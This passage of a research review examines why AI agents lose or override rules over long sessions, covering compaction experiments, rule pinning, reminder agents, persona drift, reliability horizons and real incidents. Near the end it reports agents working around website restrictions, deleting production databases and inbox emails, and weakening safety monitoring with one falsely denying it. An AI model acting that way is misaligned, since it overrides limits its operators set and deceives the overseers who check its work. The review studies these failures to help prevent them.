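In the experiments so far, the instruction was in the context whenever the agent acted. *Governance Decay*, by Shiyang Chen, compares how agents respond to the same request before and after compaction. Each session began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. Routine work followed, and then a request that the agent could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checked the agent's action, for example by reading the recipient's address. Each figure in the table is based on 27 episodes, with nine tasks run three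 times each.

| Model | Violations, rule never given | Rule in full view | After compaction | Rule pinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
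| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% | 0% |

The experiment had 1,323 episodes across seven conditions, so the rise from 0% to 30% is based on two groups of 189 episodes. As the first column shows, agents that had never received the rule complied 53% of the time. Agents with the rule in view always complied, and after compaction compliance was 70%. On the measure of effective retention that Wang and colleagues use, (70 − 53)/(100 − 53), the rule kept about 36% of its effect.

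DeepSeek and Kimi committed violations more often after compaction than with no rule. Chen suggests this is because the summary presents the pending task as routine and leaves out the rule against it. That is plausible, but the differences are six episodes for DeepSeek and three for Kimi, which could easily be chance.

Violations depended on whether the summary kept the rule. Three other models read 81 of the summaries and voted on whether each still contained the rule. The agent never broke the rule in the 18 episodes where the summary contained it, but broke it 40% of the time in the other 63. Summaries that omit the rule may also be worse in other ways, so Chen tested for cause and effect by editing summaries for GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of episodes when the rule was cut from the summary, and in none when it was put back into the same summary. It also never broke the rule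 in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, though that is short for a working agent.

As the summary limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction had a larger effect, with violations reaching 78% after four rounds. An agent that works for days may go through many more rounds.

Compaction also affected some kinds of rules more than others. It raised violations by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a spending limit or a ban on outside email, but by only 6 points for rules that models tend to follow without being told. Attempts to delete a production table were in the second group and rose by 14 points, or about three episodes in 21. Training therefore partly protects the rule about the production database if the forbidden command is obviously destructive. A command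 that only rewrites some rows looks more like ordinary work, so the rule may be the agent's only reason not to run it.

### Pinning the rule

Chen tests a form of re-injection called pinning. The software stores the rule's exact words separately, protects them from compaction, and puts them back into the context after every summary. Pinning brought violations to 0% for all seven models and added about 47 tokens each time. The agents completed 99% of allowed requests that resembled forbidden ones, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary history, so pinning did not make them overcautious. It also worked when the software stored the relevant rule among 15 irrelevant ones.

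Real agents may benefit less from pinning. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, putting the rule back after compaction reduced unauthorised deletions but did not end them. Pinning may have worked better for Chen's agents because they made a single decision about a request that plainly matched the rule, while the inbox agents had to keep applying theirs as they worked. Pinning also requires a rule that software can identify and quote, but a preference that a user reveals over several messages is not stated in any single sentence.

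### Keeping only the plan

Preserving one important passage may not be enough for an agent to do its job. Mehta and Datta's *Plans Fade Fast* first measured hidden states, then tested what happens when an agent loses its history. Llama-3.1-70B attempted each of 30 simulated household tasks five times under each of four policies.

| What stayed in the context | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7% |
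| System prompt and four latest messages | 22.0% |
| The same, plus the agent's plan | 20.7% |
| The same as the second row, plus occasional reminders of the plan | 24.7% |

Deleting the history more than halved the success rate, and keeping the plan did not help. The last three rows differ by only a few runs out of 150. A likely explanation is that the agent also lost its record of where it had looked and what it had moved. Without that record, an agent with a plan to find a mug, heat it and put it on a shelf can keep searching the same cupboards.

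The test does not show that the plan was unimportant, because no condition removed only the plan or replaced it with unrelated text of the same length. The amount of text also differed between policies. Mehta and Datta no longer have the results for individual tasks, so they cannot calculate the uncertainty in these averages. In a separate test on 30 tasks, the number solved changed by at most one when the plan was inserted repeatedly.

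A summary also has to stay correct as information changes. Patel (2026), discussed in *Ground Truth First* (2026), tested this by asking about facts that users had revised during long conversations, such as their address. GPT-5.4 answered 92% of the questions correctly with the full conversation in its context, but only 77% when it had to rely on a limited set of its own notes. It could evidently understand the revisions when it had the full text, so the errors came from how it maintained the notes.

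In a further test, accuracy fell from 68% to 28% as the conversations became 24 times longer. Giving the agent proportionally more room for notes left accuracy at 28%. The test had only 25 questions, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected, but a shortage of space is not the obvious cause. An agent must notice that a new statement replaces an old one, find the old entry and change it, and a longer conversation gives it more chances to miss an update.

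Keeping every version of a fact can also cause errors. *Ground Truth First* reports that a model answered 79 of 81 questions correctly when its memory recorded changes in ordinary prose, but only 72 when the memory listed old and new values as separate dated records, because the model could see the outdated values again. These experiments concern facts, but an agent that keeps notes on its instructions has the same problem whenever a user revises one.

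### A second agent that gives reminders

In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left the working agent unchanged and added a second agent to remember for it. At each step, the second agent reads the latest eight messages and updates its notes on requirements, facts about the system and failed attempts. It then either sends the working agent a short reminder or stays silent. In one airline task, the working agent was about to pay compensation to a customer who claimed to have Gold status, although the records listed the customer as an ordinary member. The second agent prevented the mistake by reminding the working agent to rely on the records.

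Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 45.9% of 85 command-line tasks when Claude Opus 4.6 gave the reminders, up from 37.6%. When Opus 4.6 also did the work, the gain was smaller, at two tasks (from 43.5% to 45.9%). Wu and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using Sonnet 4.5 as the working agent on 278 customer-service tasks.

| Help given to the working agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
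| None | 55.0% |
| Notes, with reminders only when useful | 61.2% |
| Notes, with a reminder at every step | 61.5% |
| All the notes at every step | 58.6% |
| Reminders from an agent that keeps no notes | 60.8% |
| Automatic search of a general memory store | 60.8% |

Wu and colleagues favour selective reminders because they scored highest when the three types of customer service were weighted equally, but most of these methods had similar overall scores. The most informative result is in the fifth row, where an agent without long-term notes helped almost as much as one with them, so much of the benefit may have come from a stronger model checking the work at every step. The quality of the helper also mattered, since an untrained 27-billion-parameter model slightly reduced a larger agent's score on another set of tasks and helped only after training.

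### Separating the model's failures from the software's

One way to find the source of a failure is to change the software while keeping the model the same. Chen did this with the five company policies by having one model write the summary and another act on it. Each cell below gives the violation rate over 15 episodes.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
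| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke rules in about half of its episodes when it worked from a summary by DeepSeek or Claude, so it had seemed unaffected by compaction mostly because of the summaries it wrote. Chen concludes that the summariser, rather than the acting model, causes the failure. This is slightly overstated, because Claude broke the rules about a third as often as DeepSeek did when both worked from the same DeepSeek summaries.

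Developers choose what to compress as well as which model compresses it. Compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in a system message that the software left untouched, but it raised them by 50 percentage points when the same rule was in a user's instruction. The violation rate was 0% when the software kept the oldest and newest messages, and 38% when it kept only the newest. Existing agent software showed the same weakness. GLM broke the rules in 70% of 20 episodes when it used a summarising component from LangMem, a library for giving agents memory. These are failures of the software, and a better model would remove them only if it also wrote better summaries.

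When a model ignores a rewritten system prompt or copies its own errors, the relevant text is in its context, so the failure is in the model. Inherited drift involves both the software and the model. The software supplies a history full of bad decisions, and some models continue making them, but GPT-5.1 does not.

Developers can test whether the software or the model is causing violations in their own systems by restoring a lost rule and running the same task again. The software caused any violations that disappear, and the model caused the rest. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, 30 sessions had unauthorised deletions. By this test, the software caused them in about 17 sessions and the model in the other 13.

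## Observations of deployed systems

Deployed agents can work for days on real jobs rather than tests, as when a company gives an agent one rule and then leaves it alone. It is hard to learn from these deployments because operators rarely record what was in the context at each step, and they can't rerun the same day without the rule for comparison.

### Testing copies of real sessions

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem by using recordings of 57 long sessions, which 29 people donated from their own work with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. The sessions contain 12,210 user turns, and the software compacted their history 169 times. To compare 23 models, the study used one session of 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps.

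Researchers measured whether a model keeps its assistant manner over a conversation. A model asked for its favourite programming language in a fresh chat will often reply that it has no preferences, but after a long coding session it may answer "Python" and give reasons.

Their method, snapshot-then-probe, takes the transcript up to a chosen step and gives a copy to the model. It adds a line that sets the coding task aside, asks one question, saves the answer and throws the copy away. The session itself never contains the question, so one measurement cannot affect the next. In a second copy, meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure replaces the real session. A judge model that doesn't know which copy an answer came from scores it from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like), and

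drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.38 after filler and 1.67 after the session, a gap of about 0.7. On five questions about coding, 17 of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Model size did not predict the size of the gap.

| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Small: 0.27 | Large: 0.50 |
| Cohere | Command R7B: −0.15 | Command A: 0.47 |
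| NVIDIA | Nemotron Nano 30B: 0.33 | Nemotron Super 120B: 0.83 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-mini: 0.65 | GPT-5: 0.28 |
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5: 0.83 | Opus 4.1: −0.05 |

Ding and colleagues call the lack of drift in Opus 4.1 the most pressing open question. The explanation may be that its score had little room to fall. It scored only 0.88 after filler, so it was already talking freely about its preferences. A Claude agent produced the session, which also weakens the comparison between companies. Every other company's model was reading another model's work, and nobody has tested how far most of these models drift in sessions of their own.

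The change in manner came early. Ding and colleagues sampled the first 1,500 steps closely for four models.

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |

For the three models that drifted, each figure is uncertain by about 0.4, so the small rises after step 25 may be noise. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was slightly larger in the first third than in the last. The test design could explain some of this lack of change, because the model normally saw a window of about 30,000 characters regardless of session length. But a rerun with the full history also found almost no change from start to end (+0.01, interval −0.17 to +0.18).

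Compaction also made little difference. Over the 169 compactions, the gap changed by −0.03 on average, within the 0.08 margin that the researchers had set in advance as too small to matter. This is consistent with the experiments in which compaction removed a rule, because a model can pick up a manner again from the remaining coding text but cannot recover a prohibition that the summary omits. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects shifted the models' manner by about as much as the real session did, which suggests that the models were responding to the kind of text in their context and had not forgotten anything in particular.

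The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. When Claude Sonnet 5 answered the questions across the 57 sessions, the main judge's scores gave an average gap of 0.165. Four other judges' scores for the same kind of answers gave average gaps from −0.116 to 0.166, so some judges' scores showed no drift. The judges agreed more on which models drifted most. In tests of newer models in September 2026, Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, Fable 5.1 had 0.16 and GPT-6 had 0.01, although the GPT-6 figure covers only four of ten planned positions.

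### Manner and obedience

A model can name a favourite language without breaking any instruction from its user, so manner is a useful proxy for instruction-following only if models that lose their manner also stop following instructions. In Ding and colleagues' data, the two did not always happen together. They asked models for a single command with no introduction and no formatting. Opus 4.1 complied 17.5 percentage points less often after the real session than after filler, even though its manner had not changed. Models from other companies mostly kept complying, including several whose manner had changed a good deal. Because the instruction was in the final message, this test measures how a long history affects a new request and provides little evidence about whether models retain a rule given hours earlier.

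Reminders also separated the two. In a single inserted exchange of about 78 tokens, Ding and colleagues told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and showed it how to give a bare command. This brought almost every model's score for manner back to near the maximum, and on Claude Sonnet 5 the effect lasted for at least 100 more messages. However, the reminder practically supplied the answers to the questions that followed, which makes the result less impressive.

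Some of the reminder's benefit came from the interruption alone. In ten sessions, the average score was 1.54 with no reminder, 2.00 with an unrelated exchange about converting units, and 2.91 with the real reminder. The effect of repeating the session's original goal word for word faded towards zero.

The unrelated exchange worked as well as the real reminder at getting instructions followed. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 5 met four strict format requirements, such as writing a list in a fixed order.

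| Inserted exchange | Right after it | About 100 messages later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Reminder about manner and format | 95.0% | 85.4% |
| Unrelated unit conversions | 97.1% | 81.7% |

The reminder continued to affect the agent's tone, but after 100 messages it had lost most of its effect on how well the agent followed instructions. A company that checked only tone would have concluded that the reminder was still working.

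### Ageing in agents that keep notes

Many deployed assistants carry notes from one session to the next, sometimes for months. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, use the word "aging" for the decline in such an agent's reliability while its model's weights stay the same. They describe four ways it can happen:

- Compression: the agent rewrites its notes and drops a detail that it will need later.
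- Interference: the detail is still there, but similar entries crowd it out.
- Revision: a fact changes and the agent goes on using the old version.
- Maintenance: someone replaces the model or moves the stored notes, and the agent loses what it knew.

A planner that keeps enforcing a diet its user has given up is an example of revision. The fault here is that the planner retained the instruction.

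Zhu and colleagues simulated these agents because researchers can seldom separate the causes using production records. A program generated up to 200 sessions of 1,700 to 2,000 words each, inserted facts, changed some of those facts, and later tested the agents on them. Across more than 400 runs with ten memory systems and six models, accuracy generally fell as sessions accumulated.

To find the cause, they asked the agent the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the agent worked normally. In the second, it received the right entries from its own notes, which ruled out search errors. In the third, it received the original passages, which also ruled out errors in the notes. Suppose accuracy is 50% in normal use, 65% with the right notes and 90% with the original passages. Searching then accounts for 15 percentage points of error, note-taking for 25, and the model's use of what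 it has read for the remaining 10.

If an agent never makes a note of an instruction, the instruction is lost. If it makes a note but fails to find it, it acts the same way, though a better search could still recover the instruction. If the error persists even with the original passage in view, the failure is closer to neglect.

Zhu and colleagues found that agents did especially badly on questions that required combining a series of updates, such as how often a value had changed, even when the full history was in the context. Replacing the model that maintained a set of notes led to the loss of facts the notes had previously kept, whereas systems that stored material for later search were almost unaffected. A routine model upgrade could therefore remove a standing rule from an assistant's notes without anyone editing them. The simulation tested agents on facts and included no situations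 that tempted them to do something forbidden, so it is unknown how often prohibitions are lost this way.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how long agents can work is the time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

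A time horizon measures whether the agent finishes the task, not whether it retains an instruction. An agent could count as successful despite breaking a prohibition, or fail because of an arithmetic mistake despite obeying every rule. Finishing a 27-hour task shows that the agent kept its objective in some form, but it may have reconstructed the objective from its files, which seldom record prohibitions. The agent itself may also take far less than 27 hours and go through few compactions or none.

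The estimates are rough for tasks this long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's earlier tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of those tasks were that long, and METR had often guessed how long the long ones would take a human. The human times in the newer set are also mostly estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

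### From a half-life to 99% reliability

Succeeding half the time is no use for a rule about a production database, so the interesting question is how long a task an agent can complete almost every time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. On METR's earlier tasks, an agent's results looked as if it had the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. That chance is called the hazard. If it is constant, success falls exponentially with task length, and the time horizon h is a half-life like that of a radioactive element:

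P(t) = 2^(−t/h).

With h = 27 hours, the agent has a 2.5% chance of failing in each hour's worth of work. Solving the formula for t gives the longest task that it completes with probability p:

t = h · log₂(1/p).

For an 80% success rate, log₂(1/0.8) is 0.322, and 0.322 × 27 hours is about 8.7 hours. For 99%, log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145, which gives 0.39 hours, so an agent with a 27-hour horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks that would take a person about 23 minutes or less. To reach 99% on a 27-hour task, it would need a 50% horizon 69 times as long, which is about six doublings, or 22 months at the current rate.

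Later figures fit the constant-hazard model less well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, lists METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A constant hazard would put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes. However, METR derives both horizons from one fitted curve, so part of the mismatch may come from the shape of that curve.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. A new analysis of METR's data had used the Weibull distribution, which adds one number, k, to the formula:

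P(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimated k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. For humans it was about 0.37. Better models had a lower hazard throughout the task, but their k had hardly changed over the years. The table applies the formula to a 27-hour horizon and includes k = 1.5 as a hypothetical example of a rising hazard.

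| | Falling hazard, k = 0.6 | Constant hazard, k = 1 | Rising hazard, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length at 99% success | 1.4 minutes | 23 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| Task length at 80% success | 4.1 hours | 8.7 hours | 12.7 hours |
| Task length at 10% success | 200 hours | 90 hours | 60 hours |
| Chance of lasting another 27 hours after the first 27 | 70% | 50% | 28% |

If the hazard falls over the course of a job, operators benefit most from watching the start closely and can relax a little later. If it rises, the risk is greatest in the late hours, and splitting the job among fresh agents would help.

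The top row is the least reliable. METR's usual curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and predicts a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at that level are "deeply uncertain". With the human value of k, the Weibull formula predicts a 99% horizon of one second for a person with a 27-hour horizon, so it clearly becomes inaccurate at some point as tasks get shorter.

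OpenAI has recorded how its own agents perform in real work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that the agents completed without human help, taken from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

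Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The October figure would then have dropped from 46% to about 21%, and the March figure from 23% to about 5%. Both fell much less, as expected if the hazard declines. The low success rates are more striking than how they changed with task length. A constant hazard with a 27-hour horizon implies 93% success on a three-hour task, about twice the rate OpenAI's agents achieved. This gap may arise partly because everyday research tasks are messier than METR's, and because a researcher may step in for reasons other than failure. The estimates also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

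The hazard can fall even if agents do not become steadier as they work, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. These figures compare short tasks with long ones and do not record when each agent failed. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half a half-life of 100 hours. In the first hour, 25% of the runs fail. After ten hours, almost all runs on the harder tasks have failed, and the remaining runs fail at a rate of only 0.7% per hour, although no agent has improved. This may explain why the Weibull results seem to contradict those of Sinha and colleagues, who held difficulty constant by giving models the same simple addition at every turn. Their models' accuracy fell as the history grew, which means the hazard rose.

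Nobody has measured such a curve for a prohibition. The risk of losing a rule would probably jump at each compaction, so the curve would not be smooth.

### Sorting real incidents

The best-documented case of an agent losing an instruction is Summer Yue's, in which an agent began deleting emails from her inbox after compaction. The evidence that compaction dropped the instruction is Yue's own account rather than a published copy of the summary, but a reconstruction by Wang and colleagues makes that account more credible.

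Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes actions that Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude encountered a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. An agent must notice a restriction to work around it, so override explains these cases better than forgetting does. But a block on a website is not quite an instruction, and Claude may have treated some of these restrictions as technical faults. Anthropic responded to the incidents by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which works whether or not the model retains its instructions.

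OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that safeguards that come from training can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline at the first mention of suicide, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many more messages. A conversation does not change a model's weights, so this cannot be loss in the strict sense. The safeguard is still in the model, and something in the long exchange stops it from working. The statement does not establish whether this is neglect or override. In the persona experiments, by contrast, models refused more harmful questions as the dialogue went on. The results probably differ because those models were returning to their default behaviour, while ChatGPT was moving away from it.

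Two cases that OpenAI described in October 2026 are harder to classify. According to ABC News, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. These cases were override if the agents knew the monitoring was off limits, but they fit none of the three failures if the agents misread the instructions. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent but said it had no satisfying explanation.

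| Incident | Closest category | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox, February 2026 | Loss | The text of the summary |
| Claude on real websites, 2026 | Override in most cases | Whether Claude took the restrictions for someone's wishes or for faults |
| ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations, 2025 | Neglect or override | The model's reasoning before the unsafe answers |
| PocketOS database, April 2026 | Neglect or override | The agent's reasoning before the deletion |
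| OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | Unsorted | Whether the agents knew that the monitoring was off limits |
| Replit database, July 2025 | Unsorted | The agent's context when it ran the command |

No incident in the table is a clear case of neglect, but this may be mainly because neglect is harder to detect than loss or override. A shortened context can point to loss, and an agent's written reasoning can show override, but neglect leaves no comparable evidence.

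Even a perfectly sorted list of incidents would not show how often agents fail. Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. That would be a failure rate of 10% if the agents had 190 comparable opportunities to misbehave, but one in a million if they had 19 million. Some companies also search their logs more thoroughly than others, so the most thorough company may appear to have the worst agents.

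Incidents are also reported because they do damage. Nobody in a real office would report a session in which compaction dropped a rule but the agent happened to do no harm, as in many of Wang and colleagues' runs. Sessions in which agents keep a rule through a week of work and several compactions aren't reported either. To find out whether compaction raises the risk, an investigator would need to compare similar sessions without compaction, which published incidents don't include.
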